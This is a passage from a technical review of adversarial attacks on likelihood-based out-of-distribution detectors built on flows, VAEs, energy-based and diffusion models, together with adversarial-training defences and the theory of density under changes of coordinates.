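Suppose normal data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model has learned this distribution exactly. The log-likelihood then depends only on an input's distance from the origin, so a threshold on likelihood is also a threshold on distance. About 99% of normal samples lie within 57.07 of the origin, so a detector that rejects everything farther out has a false-alarm rate of about 1%. An input at a distance of 60 is clearly abnormal, since fewer than one normal sample in ten billion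 lies that far out.

The shortest route to acceptance is straight towards the origin. (In their analysis of Gaussian models, Pope and colleagues derived the mirror image of this rule: the best way to lower a likelihood is to move directly away from the mean.) A move of length ε along this line raises the log-likelihood by

$$\varepsilon\,\|x\| - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

The outlier has to move 60 − 57.07 = 2.93, which raises its log-likelihood by about 171 nats. The move averages about 0.05 in each of the 3,072 coordinates, which have a standard deviation of 1. If these were pixels with a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, the typical change would be about 3 levels. Two normal samples are typically 78 apart, so the move is less than 4% of that distance.

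Random noise of the same length would almost certainly fail. In so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line towards the origin, so the noise would move the outlier slightly further out, to a distance of about 60.07. A detector can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to attack.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole population of outliers. Samples from a Gaussian with a standard deviation 8% too large lie at a distance of about 60, and the detector catches more than 99.9% of them. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 5, or 0.09 per coordinate, could get more than 99% of them accepted. Outliers further away need larger changes, and one at a distance of 100 would need 0.77 per coordinate, which is not a small perturbation.

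The correlation between pixels in real images helps the attacker. If two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98, their difference divided by √2 has variance 0.02, while their sum divided by √2 has variance 1.98. Reducing the scaled difference from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the log-likelihood by 1.25 nats. The same reduction in the scaled sum raises it by 0.013 nats, about a hundredth as much. The attacker can therefore raise the likelihood of such data most efficiently by making neighbouring pixels more alike, which smooths the image.

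Trained flows differ from this example. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) measured how far Glow's codes lie from the origin. A perfect fit would put the codes of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of about 55.4, but the average distances for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA were all between 42 and 54. A flow's score also depends on the volume term. The example shows that small perturbations can defeat even an exact likelihood when the outlier is close enough to the threshold, but experiments are needed to find out how close real OOD images are.

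### Noise images against Glow

Pope and colleagues ran the attack on Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of bedrooms. They started from uniform noise and used projected gradient ascent to raise its likelihood, changing each value by at most 8 grey levels. One of the resulting images scored 4.2 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. They describe the scores at this limit as on a par with those of in-distribution images.

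That is a large improvement for noise, since Nalisnick and colleagues' noise images scored 15.8 under a different Glow model trained on the same data. But 4.2 is still worse than the clean CIFAR-10 average of 3.4, a difference of about 2,500 bits over the whole image. Whether a detector would accept the image depends on how widely the scores of normal images vary, which Pope and colleagues don't report. One of their clean images, a frog, scored 1.6, so the spread is evidently wide, and a score of 4.2 may not be unusual for a normal image.

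The evidence consists of displayed examples. The paper's tables of average scores cover only false alarms, so they give no success rate for noise images. The abstract extends the claim to RealNVP, but the paper's RealNVP results also cover only false alarms.

Starting from noise also limits what any attack could achieve. Suppose that the noise is spread evenly over all 256 grey levels. At most 2^(bD) images can score b bits per dimension or better, because otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than one. Each of those images is within 8 grey levels of at most 17^D others. The fraction of noise images that an attacker can bring to a score of b is therefore at most

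$$\left(\frac{2^{b} \times 17}{256}\right)^{D}$$

With D = 3,072, this fraction is negligible unless b is at least log₂(256/17), or about 3.9. No attack within this budget could therefore bring ordinary full-range noise down to 3.4 for any model, and a score of 4.2 is close to the lowest possible. This limit applies to probabilities of 8-bit images. A density evaluated at exact pixel values, without averaging over each grey level, could give a score below it. Photographs and drawings are much less random than noise, so the limit for them is far looser, and the noise results may well understate what an attacker could do with them.

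### A spiral that scores like a face

In the same direction, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, attacked a Glow model trained on CelebA faces of 64 × 64 pixels. Most of the paper concerns detectors built on classifiers, but the same algorithm works on likelihoods. It doesn't push the score as high as possible. It picks a real face and adjusts the OOD image until the two have the same negative log-likelihood f, by minimising

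$$J(x) = \big(f(x) - f(x_{\text{face}})\big)^2$$

The starting image was a coloured spiral with a negative log-likelihood of 3.53. For each of 160 faces, the algorithm added random noise to the spiral and then took up to 10,000 gradient steps, keeping the ℓ2 norm of the total change at or below 10. The negative log-likelihoods of the 160 altered spirals had almost the same distribution as those of the faces. Some of the altered spirals shown had values between 0 and 1, which makes them far more likely under the model than the original.

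A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would accept about 95% of these images, since their scores would match those of faces. An attacker could raise that share by always matching the score of a face well within the accepted range. Matching scores would also work better than maximising them against a detector that rejects suspiciously high likelihoods, because the matched scores would not be unusual.

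The 160 attacks are closer to one success than to 160, because they all began from the same spiral and differed only in their target. A score that moves gradually from 3.53 to that of the most likely face passes through the values in between, so an attack that can reach the hardest target can generally reach the easier ones. Liang and colleagues also show altered versions of two checkerboards that still look alike but have different scores. Spirals and checkerboards are simple geometric patterns, though, and they don't test Glow with photographs of anything other than faces.

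The perturbation budget is also fairly large. These images have 12,288 values, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 length of 10 is equivalent to changing every value by about 0.09, or 23 grey levels. Pope and colleagues allowed a change of at most 8 levels per value, which would have a length of only 3.5 on the same images. An attacker could also concentrate the perturbation in one place and turn about 33 of the 4,096 pixels from black to white. These changes would not turn a spiral into a face, so the detector is still wrong to accept the result, but the experiment is weak evidence about perturbations too faint to notice.

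Liang and colleagues suggest that Glow is vulnerable because there are so few training images compared with the size of the code space. Many "holes" remain where no training image lands, and an attacker can put an OOD code in one of them, close to a normal code. Liang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which covers only the density of the code and not the volume term.

### Other models with a likelihood score

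The most successful attack on record was against VAEs. Choi and colleagues trained one VAE on MNIST and another on Fashion-MNIST, and scored inputs with a tighter version of the ELBO that averages over 16 sampled codes. They attacked this score with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step. The AUROC on the attacked inputs fell to 0.000 for the MNIST model and 0.001 for the Fashion-MNIST one, meaning that nearly every attacked input ranked above nearly every normal one. Both models separated unperturbed random noise from normal images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000.

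The paper describes the starting inputs only as "rubbish inputs". It also doesn't state the perturbation budget, so we can't tell whether the perturbations were small. But the single-step method is a weak attack by current standards, so a stronger one should do at least as well with the same budget.

Results were more mixed for energy-based models, which assign a likelihood without fixing its overall scale. Liang and colleagues attacked JEM, an energy-based model that computes the likelihood from a classifier's outputs, after training it on CIFAR-10. They altered images of a spiral so that the classifier's outputs matched those for normal images. The likelihood's AUROC on the altered images was 0.559, little better than chance. The ℓ2 budget was again 10, but each image has only 3,072 values, so this allows an average change of about 46 grey levels per value.

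When Liang and colleagues started from random noise instead, many of the results looked like CIFAR-10 images, which a detector could reasonably accept. They think the training method may be the reason. It raises the likelihood of real images and lowers that of images generated during training, so training has already lowered the likelihood of many of the inputs an attacker might reach.

### Diffusion models

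Arvinte and colleagues presented the most detailed study of attacks that raise the likelihood a diffusion model assigns to an image at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. They devised six attacks on one model trained on CIFAR-10 and applied them to 20 samples. They wanted to find out whether an image could be both likely and complex, and they measured complexity by the image's size after PNG compression.

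The table shows one example of each attack. Scores are log-likelihoods per value, so higher means more likely. They come from the fast 21-step estimate, which the attacker optimises, and the accurate 1,001-step estimate. A perturbation limit of 0.06 is nearly 8 grey levels, and 0.16 is about 20.

| Attack | Starting point and limit | Fast score | Accurate score | PNG bytes per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
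| None | CIFAR-10 test image | 2.38 | 2.33 | 0.802 |
| Near-sample | test image, 0.06 per value | 3.77 | 3.49 | 0.783 |
| High-complexity | test image, 0.06 per value, with a reward for fine detail | 2.41 | 2.18 | 0.876 |
| Random region | noise image, 0.16 per value | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.831 |
| Prior-only | noise image, 0.16 per value, raising only the density of the code | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.858 |
| Unrestricted | mid-grey image, any valid pixel values | 4.88 | 3.72 | 0.603 |
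| Reverse integration | code of a test image, 0.16 per value of the code | 4.67 | 6.69 | 0.400 |

Arvinte and colleagues conclude that the likelihood is robust against attacks that seek both high likelihood and high complexity. Their results support this within the limits of the test. The high-complexity attack failed to raise the likelihood of most samples, and all the images with very high scores were simple. When they increased the reward for fine detail on a picture of a cat from 0.1 to 3, its likelihood fell from 3.10 to 1.96.

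A likelihood-based detector doesn't measure complexity, though, and the unrestricted attack produced images of nearly one colour that scored above the CIFAR-10 test images. An attacker can obtain such images without gradients. Arvinte and colleagues scored seven single-colour images and got values from 4.63 to 7.55, against 2.33 for the test image in the table. Black images with a smooth pattern added scored between 6.61 and 7.46. A threshold that accepts ordinary photographs would accept all of them. The claim of robustness therefore applies to a different detector, which corrects the likelihood for complexity, as the paper recommends.

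Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found the same preference with a different method. Each denoising step normally adds a little randomness. They left it out after a chosen point, which steers the process towards high-density images. The resulting images almost always had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples. Removing the randomness early, while the image was still very noisy, produced blank images. Removing it later produced cartoon-like images, although the training data contained no cartoons, and removing it near the end produced blurry ones. Karczewski and colleagues also found that blurring an image raises its likelihood.

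These images are further cases of likelihood inversion, since they are unfamiliar but have high likelihoods. Nobody made them by slightly perturbing an input that a detector had rejected. An attacker can exploit the inversion only if a blank or blurred image serves the purpose. Such an image might be enough for someone who wants a blocked camera to go unnoticed, but not for someone who wants a mailbox read as a stop sign.

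Only two of the six attacks, random region and prior-only, start from an OOD input and limit how much they change it. The random-region attack never produced an image that scored above the average for clean test images. But an image can pass without scoring above that average, so this result doesn't show that the detector rejected the attacked images.

The random-region attack was also the least stable of the six, and its score sometimes got worse as it ran. Arvinte and colleagues see this as a sign of gradient masking, where the gradients don't lead the attacker to better inputs even though such inputs may exist. Dropping the volume term from the objective made the optimisation much steadier, which suggests that the original attack was not finding the best perturbations. Computation also limited the attack, since each step took about 34 seconds and 48 GB of memory, and a full run of 500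 steps would take nearly five hours.

The near-sample attack gives the best indication of how much a small perturbation can change this kind of score, although it started from in-distribution images, which a detector would normally accept anyway. In the displayed example, a change of less than 8 grey levels raised the accurate score by 1.16 per value, or about 3,560 over the whole image. The fast estimate rose by 1.39 per value, so more than four-fifths of the gain remained under the accurate calculation. The attacked images looked smoother than the originals, as expected from the Gaussian example. Arvinte and colleagues didn't try the attack on a natural OOD image, but one that gained as much would pass if it had started less than 1.16 per value below the threshold.

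### Work from 2025 and 2026

A search of preprints found no attacks from 2025 or 2026 on OOD detectors that use diffusion or flow-matching likelihoods. Some may exist, but the 2023 workshop study remains the main evidence for these models.

Researchers have continued to attack other detectors. *HALO* (2025) describes attacks that raise or lower scores derived from a classifier's output probabilities. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacks detectors that recognise AI-generated images by how well a diffusion model can reconstruct them. Neither result applies directly to likelihood-based detectors, since a perturbation that changes a classifier's confidence or a reconstruction error may barely change a likelihood.

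*Devil is in the Details* (2025) comes closer, though its purpose is to control the amount of detail in generated images. At each step of generation, the method adds a multiple of the log-density gradient to the model's velocity, chosen so that the log-density changes at a prescribed rate. This lets the user set the finished image's likelihood in advance. An attacker could in principle use this to keep a score within the normal range, much as Liang and colleagues did by matching faces. However, the method generates new images rather than disguising an existing one.

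The lack of tests matters for detectors that people now propose for security. *FlowGuard* tests its detector on CIFAR-10 against artificial queries from two model-stealing methods, MAZE and DisGUIDE. The detector caught 96.5% of the MAZE queries and all of the DisGUIDE queries, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. Neither method tries to make its queries likely under the defender's model. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who did so could narrow the gap between attack queries and normal ones, and leaves that test to future work.

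In a small published example with five queries of each kind, the MAZE queries had log-likelihoods of around −1,400, the legitimate ones were all above 8,400, and the threshold was 5,000. A MAZE query would have to gain roughly 6,400 to pass, which is 1.8 times what the near-sample attack gained on a different model with a budget of nearly 8 grey levels. So a faint perturbation might not be enough. But a model thief has no reason to keep the perturbation faint, because the query doesn't have to resemble any particular image. It only has to pass the detector and get a useful answer from the model behind it. Smoother queries might do both, and making them wouldn't require access to the detector's gradients.

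### When the defender raises the likelihood

Some defences change an input in the same way an attacker would, by raising its likelihood. In 2018, Song and colleagues observed that images perturbed to mislead a classifier tend to have low likelihoods under a separate generative model. They therefore adjust each input by gradient ascent on the likelihood before it reaches the classifier, a method Choi and colleagues describe as data purification. If the input is a normal photograph with adversarial noise, the adjustment should remove much of the noise and make the photograph typical again.

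The procedure cannot determine whether the input was originally a normal photograph. Given an OOD input, it climbs the same gradient as an into-distribution attack and moves the input towards a nearby image to which the model assigns a higher likelihood. Choi and colleagues warn that this has "the exact opposite of the desired effect". In the Gaussian example, a purifier that moves every input 3 units towards the origin would bring the outlier from 60 to 57, just inside the threshold of 57.07. The detector would then accept the outlier even though no attacker had altered it.

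The damage depends on when the detector computes its score. If it scores the original input before purification, the outlier is still at 60 and the detector rejects it. If it scores the purified input, the engineer needs to set the threshold using purified normal data. This solves the problem in the Gaussian example. Normal samples also move inwards by 3, so the threshold drops to 54.07 and the outlier at 57 is outside it again. This isn't guaranteed to work for a trained model, because purification may raise the scores of some OOD images more than those of normal ones. Scoring the original input avoids that risk, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who raises the likelihood before submitting the input.

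## Can a perturbation make the detector reject a familiar input, and does adversarial training help?

A false-alarm attack lowers the score of an in-distribution input until the detector rejects it. The attack lets nothing harmful through, but it denies service to legitimate users, so Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call it an availability attack in *The security of machine learning*. They give the example of a merchant who wants a competitor's sales traffic blocked as intrusions. They also warn that users who notice a system failing may stop trusting it and abandon it.

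Operators who keep the detector may loosen its threshold instead, but it then misses more outliers. In the earlier Gaussian example in 3,072 dimensions, the detector rejects anything more than 57.07 from the origin and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an attacker moves every normal input 3 units outwards, or about 0.05 per coordinate, the false-alarm rate rises to about 97%. To get it back to 1% under attack, the operator has to move the threshold to 60.07. The outlier at a distance of 60 then passes without any perturbation. So do about 61% of samples from a Gaussian with a standard deviation 8% too large, nearly all of which the detector caught at the original threshold.

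### The direction of least variance

In that example all directions are alike. Real data vary much more in some directions than in others, and this makes false-alarm attacks far cheaper. Pope and colleagues worked out the best attack for a general Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the directions along which the data vary independently, and the diagonal entries λᵢ of Λ are the variances in those directions. Among all perturbations δ of ℓ2 length ε, the one that lowers the log-likelihood the most is

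$$\delta^* = U d, \qquad d_i = \frac{c_i}{1 - \eta\lambda_i}, \qquad c = U^{\top}(\mu - x)$$

The definition of c comes from the proof in the paper's appendix, because the main text misprints it. The value of η is set so that d has length ε. It is at least 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest variance, so the denominators are negative. Since c points from the input towards the mean, every component of the perturbation points away from the mean. The denominator is closest to zero in the direction with the smallest variance, so most of the perturbation is usually in that direction.

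Suppose there are two directions with variances 1 and 0.0001, and the input lies one standard deviation from the mean in each. With ε = 0.1, η is about 11,000. The attack moves the input by 0.1 in the low-variance direction and 0.00009 in the high-variance one, which lowers the log-likelihood by 60 nats.

For an input exactly at the mean, c is zero and the attacker spends the whole budget on a single direction. A move of length ε along a direction of variance λ lowers the log-likelihood by

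$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\lambda}$$

With ε = 0.1, that is 50 nats for a variance of 0.0001 and 0.005 nats for a variance of 1.

Pope and colleagues also looked for a universal perturbation, a single δ to add to every input. For a Gaussian, the best choice lies along the direction of least variance and lowers the average log-likelihood by ε²/(2λ_min). An attacker could compute such a perturbation once and add it to new images without seeing them first.

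Natural images have many narrow directions because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. In the earlier example of two strongly correlated pixels, brightening one and darkening the other lowers the likelihood about a hundred times as much as brightening both. An into-distribution attack tends to smooth an image, and a false-alarm attack tends to add faint, fine-grained texture.

Random noise adds such texture too, so an attacker may not need gradients. In the two-direction example, a perturbation of length 0.1 in a random direction lowers the log-likelihood at the mean by 25 nats on average, half of what the best attack achieves. The CIFAR-10 model that Bomatter and colleagues tested almost always ranked clean images above noisy ones. The two kinds of attack differ in this respect, since random noise did not help the outlier in the previous section pass.

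For detectors built on classifiers, by contrast, making a familiar image look unfamiliar is harder than the reverse. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a detector that scores an image by the classifier's largest output. Raising one output is enough to make an unfamiliar image look familiar, but a false alarm requires lowering all the large ones. With the same limit of 0.07 per value, repeated gradient steps cut the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.01 when applied to unfamiliar images and to 0.06 when applied to familiar ones. Both attacks nearly reversed the detector's ranking, so false alarms were still easy to cause.

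### A few grey levels against Glow

Pope and colleagues used projected gradient descent to lower the likelihoods that trained flows assign to in-distribution test images. On CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.4 bits per dimension on clean images. The average rose to 6.3 when the attack could change each value by 1 grey level, 14 at 2 levels, 320 at 4 levels and 2.0 million at 8 levels.

Even the first step adds about 8,900 bits per image. At 2 levels, the photographs score about as badly as random noise, which averaged 15.8 in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment with another Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. At 4 levels, they score far worse. The averages at both levels are worse than 8, the score of a model that has learned nothing.

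Pope and colleagues report averages and set no threshold, so their figures don't give the false-alarm rate an operator needs, which is the share of familiar images that cross the threshold. An average of 320 could come from 1% of images scoring about 32,000 while the rest stayed at 3.4, though that seems unlikely given the steady rise at smaller budgets. Pope and colleagues also warn in an appendix that Glow's values were numerically unstable at budgets of 8 and above, so the figure of 2.0 million shouldn't be taken literally.

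The weakness appears in more than one model and dataset. Pope and colleagues also attacked flows trained on bedroom photographs from LSUN, a large dataset of scenes and objects, and tested RealNVP as well as Glow. They describe both architectures as extremely sensitive.

### Why the scores explode

Narrow directions explain why the likelihood falls, but they don't fully explain a fall to 2.0 million bits per dimension. If a flow's codes follow a standard normal distribution and the density of the code accounts for nearly all of the fall, an image with that score would have a code about 92,000 from the origin. Typical codes lie about 55 away. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the attack can move the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.7, so the network would have to stretch that movement by a factor of more than 50,000.

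*Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) offers a likely reason. It proves that coupling layers that only shift their inputs can have a fixed limit on how much they stretch or compress space, but layers that also rescale their inputs, as those in RealNVP and Glow usually do, have no such limit across all inputs. Training keeps these layers stable near the training images but does not constrain them elsewhere. A perturbed photograph may be close to the training data in pixel values and still fall in a region where the network is unstable.

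Behrmann and colleagues encoded images with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and then ran the network backwards to recover them. This always works in exact arithmetic, but in practice the reconstruction error was infinite for every image of random noise, 37% of texture photographs, 25% of photographs of places and 39% of images from Tiny ImageNet. It was never infinite for images from CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Where the inverse fails, the change-of-variables formula no longer applies, and they conclude that the likelihood isn't meaningful there. A detector may still reject such an input, but partly because of rounding errors.

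The instability can occur very close to the training images. Flows are usually trained on pixel values with random noise of less than one grey level added to make them continuous. Searching within the range of that noise, Behrmann and colleagues found versions of training images that a flow trained on CelebA could not reconstruct. Their search targeted the flow's inverse rather than its likelihood, so it isn't a false-alarm attack, but it shows that an attacker might need only a very small perturbation.

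Some of this is avoidable. A residual flow produced no infinite errors on any dataset. Behrmann and colleagues also kept the scale factors in a coupling flow between 0.5 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. This change made the flow more stable without worsening the likelihood (3.50 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, against 3.51 before), although the flow still has no global limit.

Stability alone doesn't prevent false alarms. A perfectly stable linear flow that models the two-direction Gaussian has to stretch the narrow direction by a factor of 100 to turn a standard deviation of 0.01 into 1. A move of 0.1 in the input then becomes 10 in the code, and the log-likelihood falls by the same 50 nats. The flow can't stretch less without fitting the data worse, because its high likelihood comes from the stretching. Doubling the scale of a direction adds one bit to the volume term and quadruples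 the penalty for a given perturbation from the mean.

### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training is the usual defence. For every training image, the procedure first finds a damaging perturbation and then adjusts the model to give the perturbed image a higher likelihood:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(x+\delta)\Big]$$

A model trained only on perturbed images fits their distribution, so it assigns lower likelihoods to clean images. Pope and colleagues therefore also trained models on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, which they called hybrid training. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid Glow averaged 3.6 bits per dimension on clean images and 5.9 under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. The ordinary Glow averaged 3.4 on clean images and 2.0 million under the same attack.

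This is a large improvement for a loss of only 0.2 bits per dimension, or about 600 bits per image. But attacked images still score 2.3 bits per dimension worse than clean ones, a difference of about 7,000 bits per image. The hybrid model scores 5.9 at 8 levels, close to the ordinary model's average of 6.3 at 1 level. If 6.3 was enough to set off the detector before, 5.9 may be enough now. Adversarial training clearly removed the extreme rise in bits per dimension, but its effect on the false-alarm rate depends on the detection threshold, which was not set.

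Training cannot remove the whole gap without making clean scores worse. If an attacker shifts each value at random by a whole number from −8 to 8, the noise has an entropy of log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits per value. No model of 8-bit images can average fewer bits than that on the noisy images, apart from a small correction for values clipped at black or white. The worst perturbation raises the score at least as much as a random one, so a model that scores 3.4 or 3.6 on clean images must score at least about 4.1 on attacked ones.

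### What the model gives up

Pope and colleagues call the trade-off between robustness and fit to clean data fundamental. It arises in the Gaussian case because the attack moves every training point away from the mean, so a model fitted to the perturbed points learns too large a variance.

Take one direction with a variance of 0.0001 and a budget of 0.1. The perturbed points have a variance of

$$\lambda + 2\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\pi}} + \varepsilon^2 \approx 0.0117$$

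The model's variance is thus 117 times too large. The attack lowered the log-likelihood by 58 nats on average under the original model, and lowers it by 0.5 under the new one. The average log-likelihood of clean data also drops, by 1.9 nats. That tradeoff is worthwhile for one direction, but an image has thousands of directions, and the losses add up across them.

In Pope and colleagues' formula, the inflation compounds, reaching a factor of (1 + α)ᵐ after m rounds of training. This requires each round to perturb the previous round's data, with a budget that grows with the spread of those data. Standard adversarial training perturbs the original data every round, with a fixed budget ε. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in all D directions, the model's standard deviation then settles at about σ + ε/√D.

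In that symmetric case, adversarial training improves the likelihoods under attack without changing the detector's decisions. Whatever variance the model has learned, its likelihood falls with distance from the mean, so training doesn't change how it ranks inputs. Once the engineer resets the threshold to the same false-alarm rate on clean data, the detector accepts and rejects the same inputs as before. Better bits per dimension are therefore weak evidence of a better detector.

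Adversarial training changes the detector's decisions when the variances differ, because it makes the detector less sensitive to low-variance directions. In the two-direction example, with a 5% false-alarm rate on clean data, an attack with a budget of 0.1 makes the original detector reject every normal input. After adversarial training, the detector rejects about 9% of them.

Suppose some OOD inputs differ from normal ones only by a shift of 0.1 in the narrow direction, which is ten standard deviations. The original detector catches essentially all of them, but the adversarially trained one catches about 8%, hardly more than its false-alarm rate. The attack moves normal inputs to where these OOD inputs lie, so no detector can accept the perturbed inputs and still reject the OOD ones. A detector that accepts normal inputs under every perturbation within a budget therefore can't detect OOD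 inputs that differ from normal data by no more than that budget.

How much this matters depends on the OOD inputs. Photographs of house numbers differ from photographs of animals by far more than 8 grey levels per value, so a detector could in principle tolerate the perturbations and still reject the OOD photographs. But faint sensor noise or a hairline crack might change each value by 8 levels or less.

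### Does the trained model still reject unfamiliar inputs?

Pope and colleagues report the hybrid model's likelihoods only for in-distribution images, clean and attacked, so this can't be answered from their tables. A brief search found no later test of an adversarially trained flow on OOD data.

An ordinary flow detects out-of-distribution images poorly even without perturbations. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) reports that Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had AUROCs of 0.24 against SVHN and 0.27 against photographs of textures. Adversarial training does not directly target these scores. It raises likelihoods around the training images, and because the density must integrate to one, likelihoods must fall elsewhere, but nothing in the objective makes them fall on SVHN's house numbers. The same paper's energy-based model reached 0.91 and 0.88 with a method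 that lowers the likelihood of images generated during training. The method's developers think this removes false peaks in the density.

The closest result for a generative model comes from *ARAE* (2020), which reports that adversarial training improves novelty detection by an autoencoder. The method trains on slightly perturbed copies of normal images, each chosen to move its code as far as possible from the original's, so that the codes learn to capture features specific to normal data. The detector scores inputs by reconstruction error, so the training may help because an autoencoder with more specific features reconstructs unfamiliar images worse. A flow can't benefit in this way because it reconstructs every image, familiar or not.

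Results for classifiers are less encouraging. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared eight adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Training against weak perturbations barely affected OOD detection, but training against strong ones made it much worse. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, the detection error of a standard confidence score was 15.32% worse than for the normal network. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found a compatible pattern with 21 detectors and 56 versions of ResNet-50. Most of the networks with below-normal accuracy were adversarially trained, and in that accuracy range, lower accuracy went with weaker OOD detection. These results suggest that robustness can reduce detection ability, but none of the detectors uses an input's likelihood, so the results don't show that this happens in flows.

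*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust! (2022)* argues that robust training should perturb OOD inputs as well as in-distribution ones. Its tests attacked both kinds of input at once, and almost all existing defences did worse than chance. Chen and colleagues had already trained classifier-based detectors on both kinds of perturbed input and found that this made them considerably more robust. The equivalent for a flow would be to raise the likelihoods of perturbed in-distribution images and lower those of perturbed OOD images. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained a flow to separate two datasets, which suggests that the architecture could do this for unperturbed images. However, this training would require examples of OOD inputs, and one attraction of likelihood-based detectors is that they don't need any.

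Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept perturbed in-distribution inputs. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, extend a flow with an attention mechanism and count it as a success when the detector flags adversarially perturbed images. Karunanayake and colleagues instead want a robust detector to pass perturbed in-distribution inputs to the classifier. Rejecting these inputs makes sense if the classifier would mislabel them and a rejection does little harm. But a detector that flags every perturbed image would let an attacker get a real stop sign rejected.

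## Would a near-perfect generative model rule these attacks out?

In the Gaussian example, small perturbations got outliers past a detector that used the exact likelihood, when the outliers started close to the threshold. The other attacks so far worked on trained models, all of which fit their data imperfectly, so a better model might resist them. Two theoretical papers raise deeper objections to this idea, one about detectors that use the true density and the other about models that come very close to it.

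### The same data in different units

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density is an unreliable sign of abnormality, even when a model has learned it exactly, because it depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. An invertible change of coordinates preserves all information and the probability of every event, but it lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it squeezes them together.

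Suppose a sensor measures light intensity x, and normal readings follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Their density is e^(−x), which is highest at zero. If an engineer records the logarithm y = ln x instead, the density of the same readings becomes

$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dy}{dx}\right|^{-1} = x\,e^{-x}$$

A reading of 0.001, perhaps from a blocked sensor, has a density of 0.999 in raw units, almost the maximum. In logarithmic units, its density is 0.001. A reading of 1 has a density of 0.37 in both units.

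Two detectors with the same 5% false-alarm rate therefore reject different readings. The one using raw units rejects readings above 3.0, while the one using logarithmic units rejects readings below 0.042 or above 4.8. The blocked sensor's reading passes only the first detector, and a reading of 4 passes only the second. Both detectors use the true density, and we can't tell from normal data which is better at catching faults. In a third set of units, u = 1 − e^(−x), normal readings are uniform between 0 and 1, so every reading has the same density and a detector can't use density to rank them.

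Le Lan and Dinh prove a general version for any strictly positive density p on a convex region. Choose any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. Some change of coordinates then makes the density at each point equal to its score. It alters only the last of the D coordinates:

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

The derivative of z_D with respect to x_D is p/s, so changing coordinates divides the old density p by p/s, and the new density is s. An anomaly can therefore rank anywhere under the true density, depending on the coordinates.

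Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two interior points while leaving the overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, unchanged. This matters for detectors that score an image only by the density of its code. A flow's full likelihood also includes the volume term, which converts the code's density back into pixel coordinates, so two perfect flows would give an image the same likelihood even if they gave its code different densities.

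### The case for keeping the usual coordinates

Engineers can have good reasons for choosing particular coordinates. For example, a logarithmic scale suits the light sensor if faults tend to multiply or divide its readings. The theorem shows that density can't identify anomalies without a choice of coordinates, but it doesn't show that pixel values are a bad choice.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely choose input features to confuse a detector, but they point out that cameras, image processing and downsampling shape the features for other purposes. They give the example of a 15,625-pixel image in which nearly all the pixels are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but the densities it gives require 1/1001.) The white pixels also occupy a thousandth of the colour volume that the near-black ones do, so both have the same density.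 A likelihood-based detector accepts the white pixels and flags a particular dark grey. Flagging the grey pixels is defensible because they are rarer, at one in 10,000, but most people would pick out the white ones.

Choosing coordinates also implies an assumption about anomalies. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a detector should estimate the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x). Changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Ranking inputs by p(x) alone is equivalent to assuming that anomalies are uniformly distributed in the chosen coordinates. The two light-sensor detectors disagree because a uniform distribution of raw intensities isn't uniform on a logarithmic scale.

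The perturbation budget depends on the coordinates too. Moving a reading from 0.01 to 0.05 changes it by 0.04 in raw units but changes its natural logarithm by about 1.6. The theorem allows any change of coordinates, whereas an attacker must stay within a budget and fool a detector whose coordinates are already fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular detector is vulnerable.

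The argument also requires the normal data to have positive density everywhere. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) assumes that the relevant OOD images could never come from the training distribution. Their true density would then be zero, and no change of coordinates could raise it. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding Gaussian noise, however little, makes the density positive everywhere.

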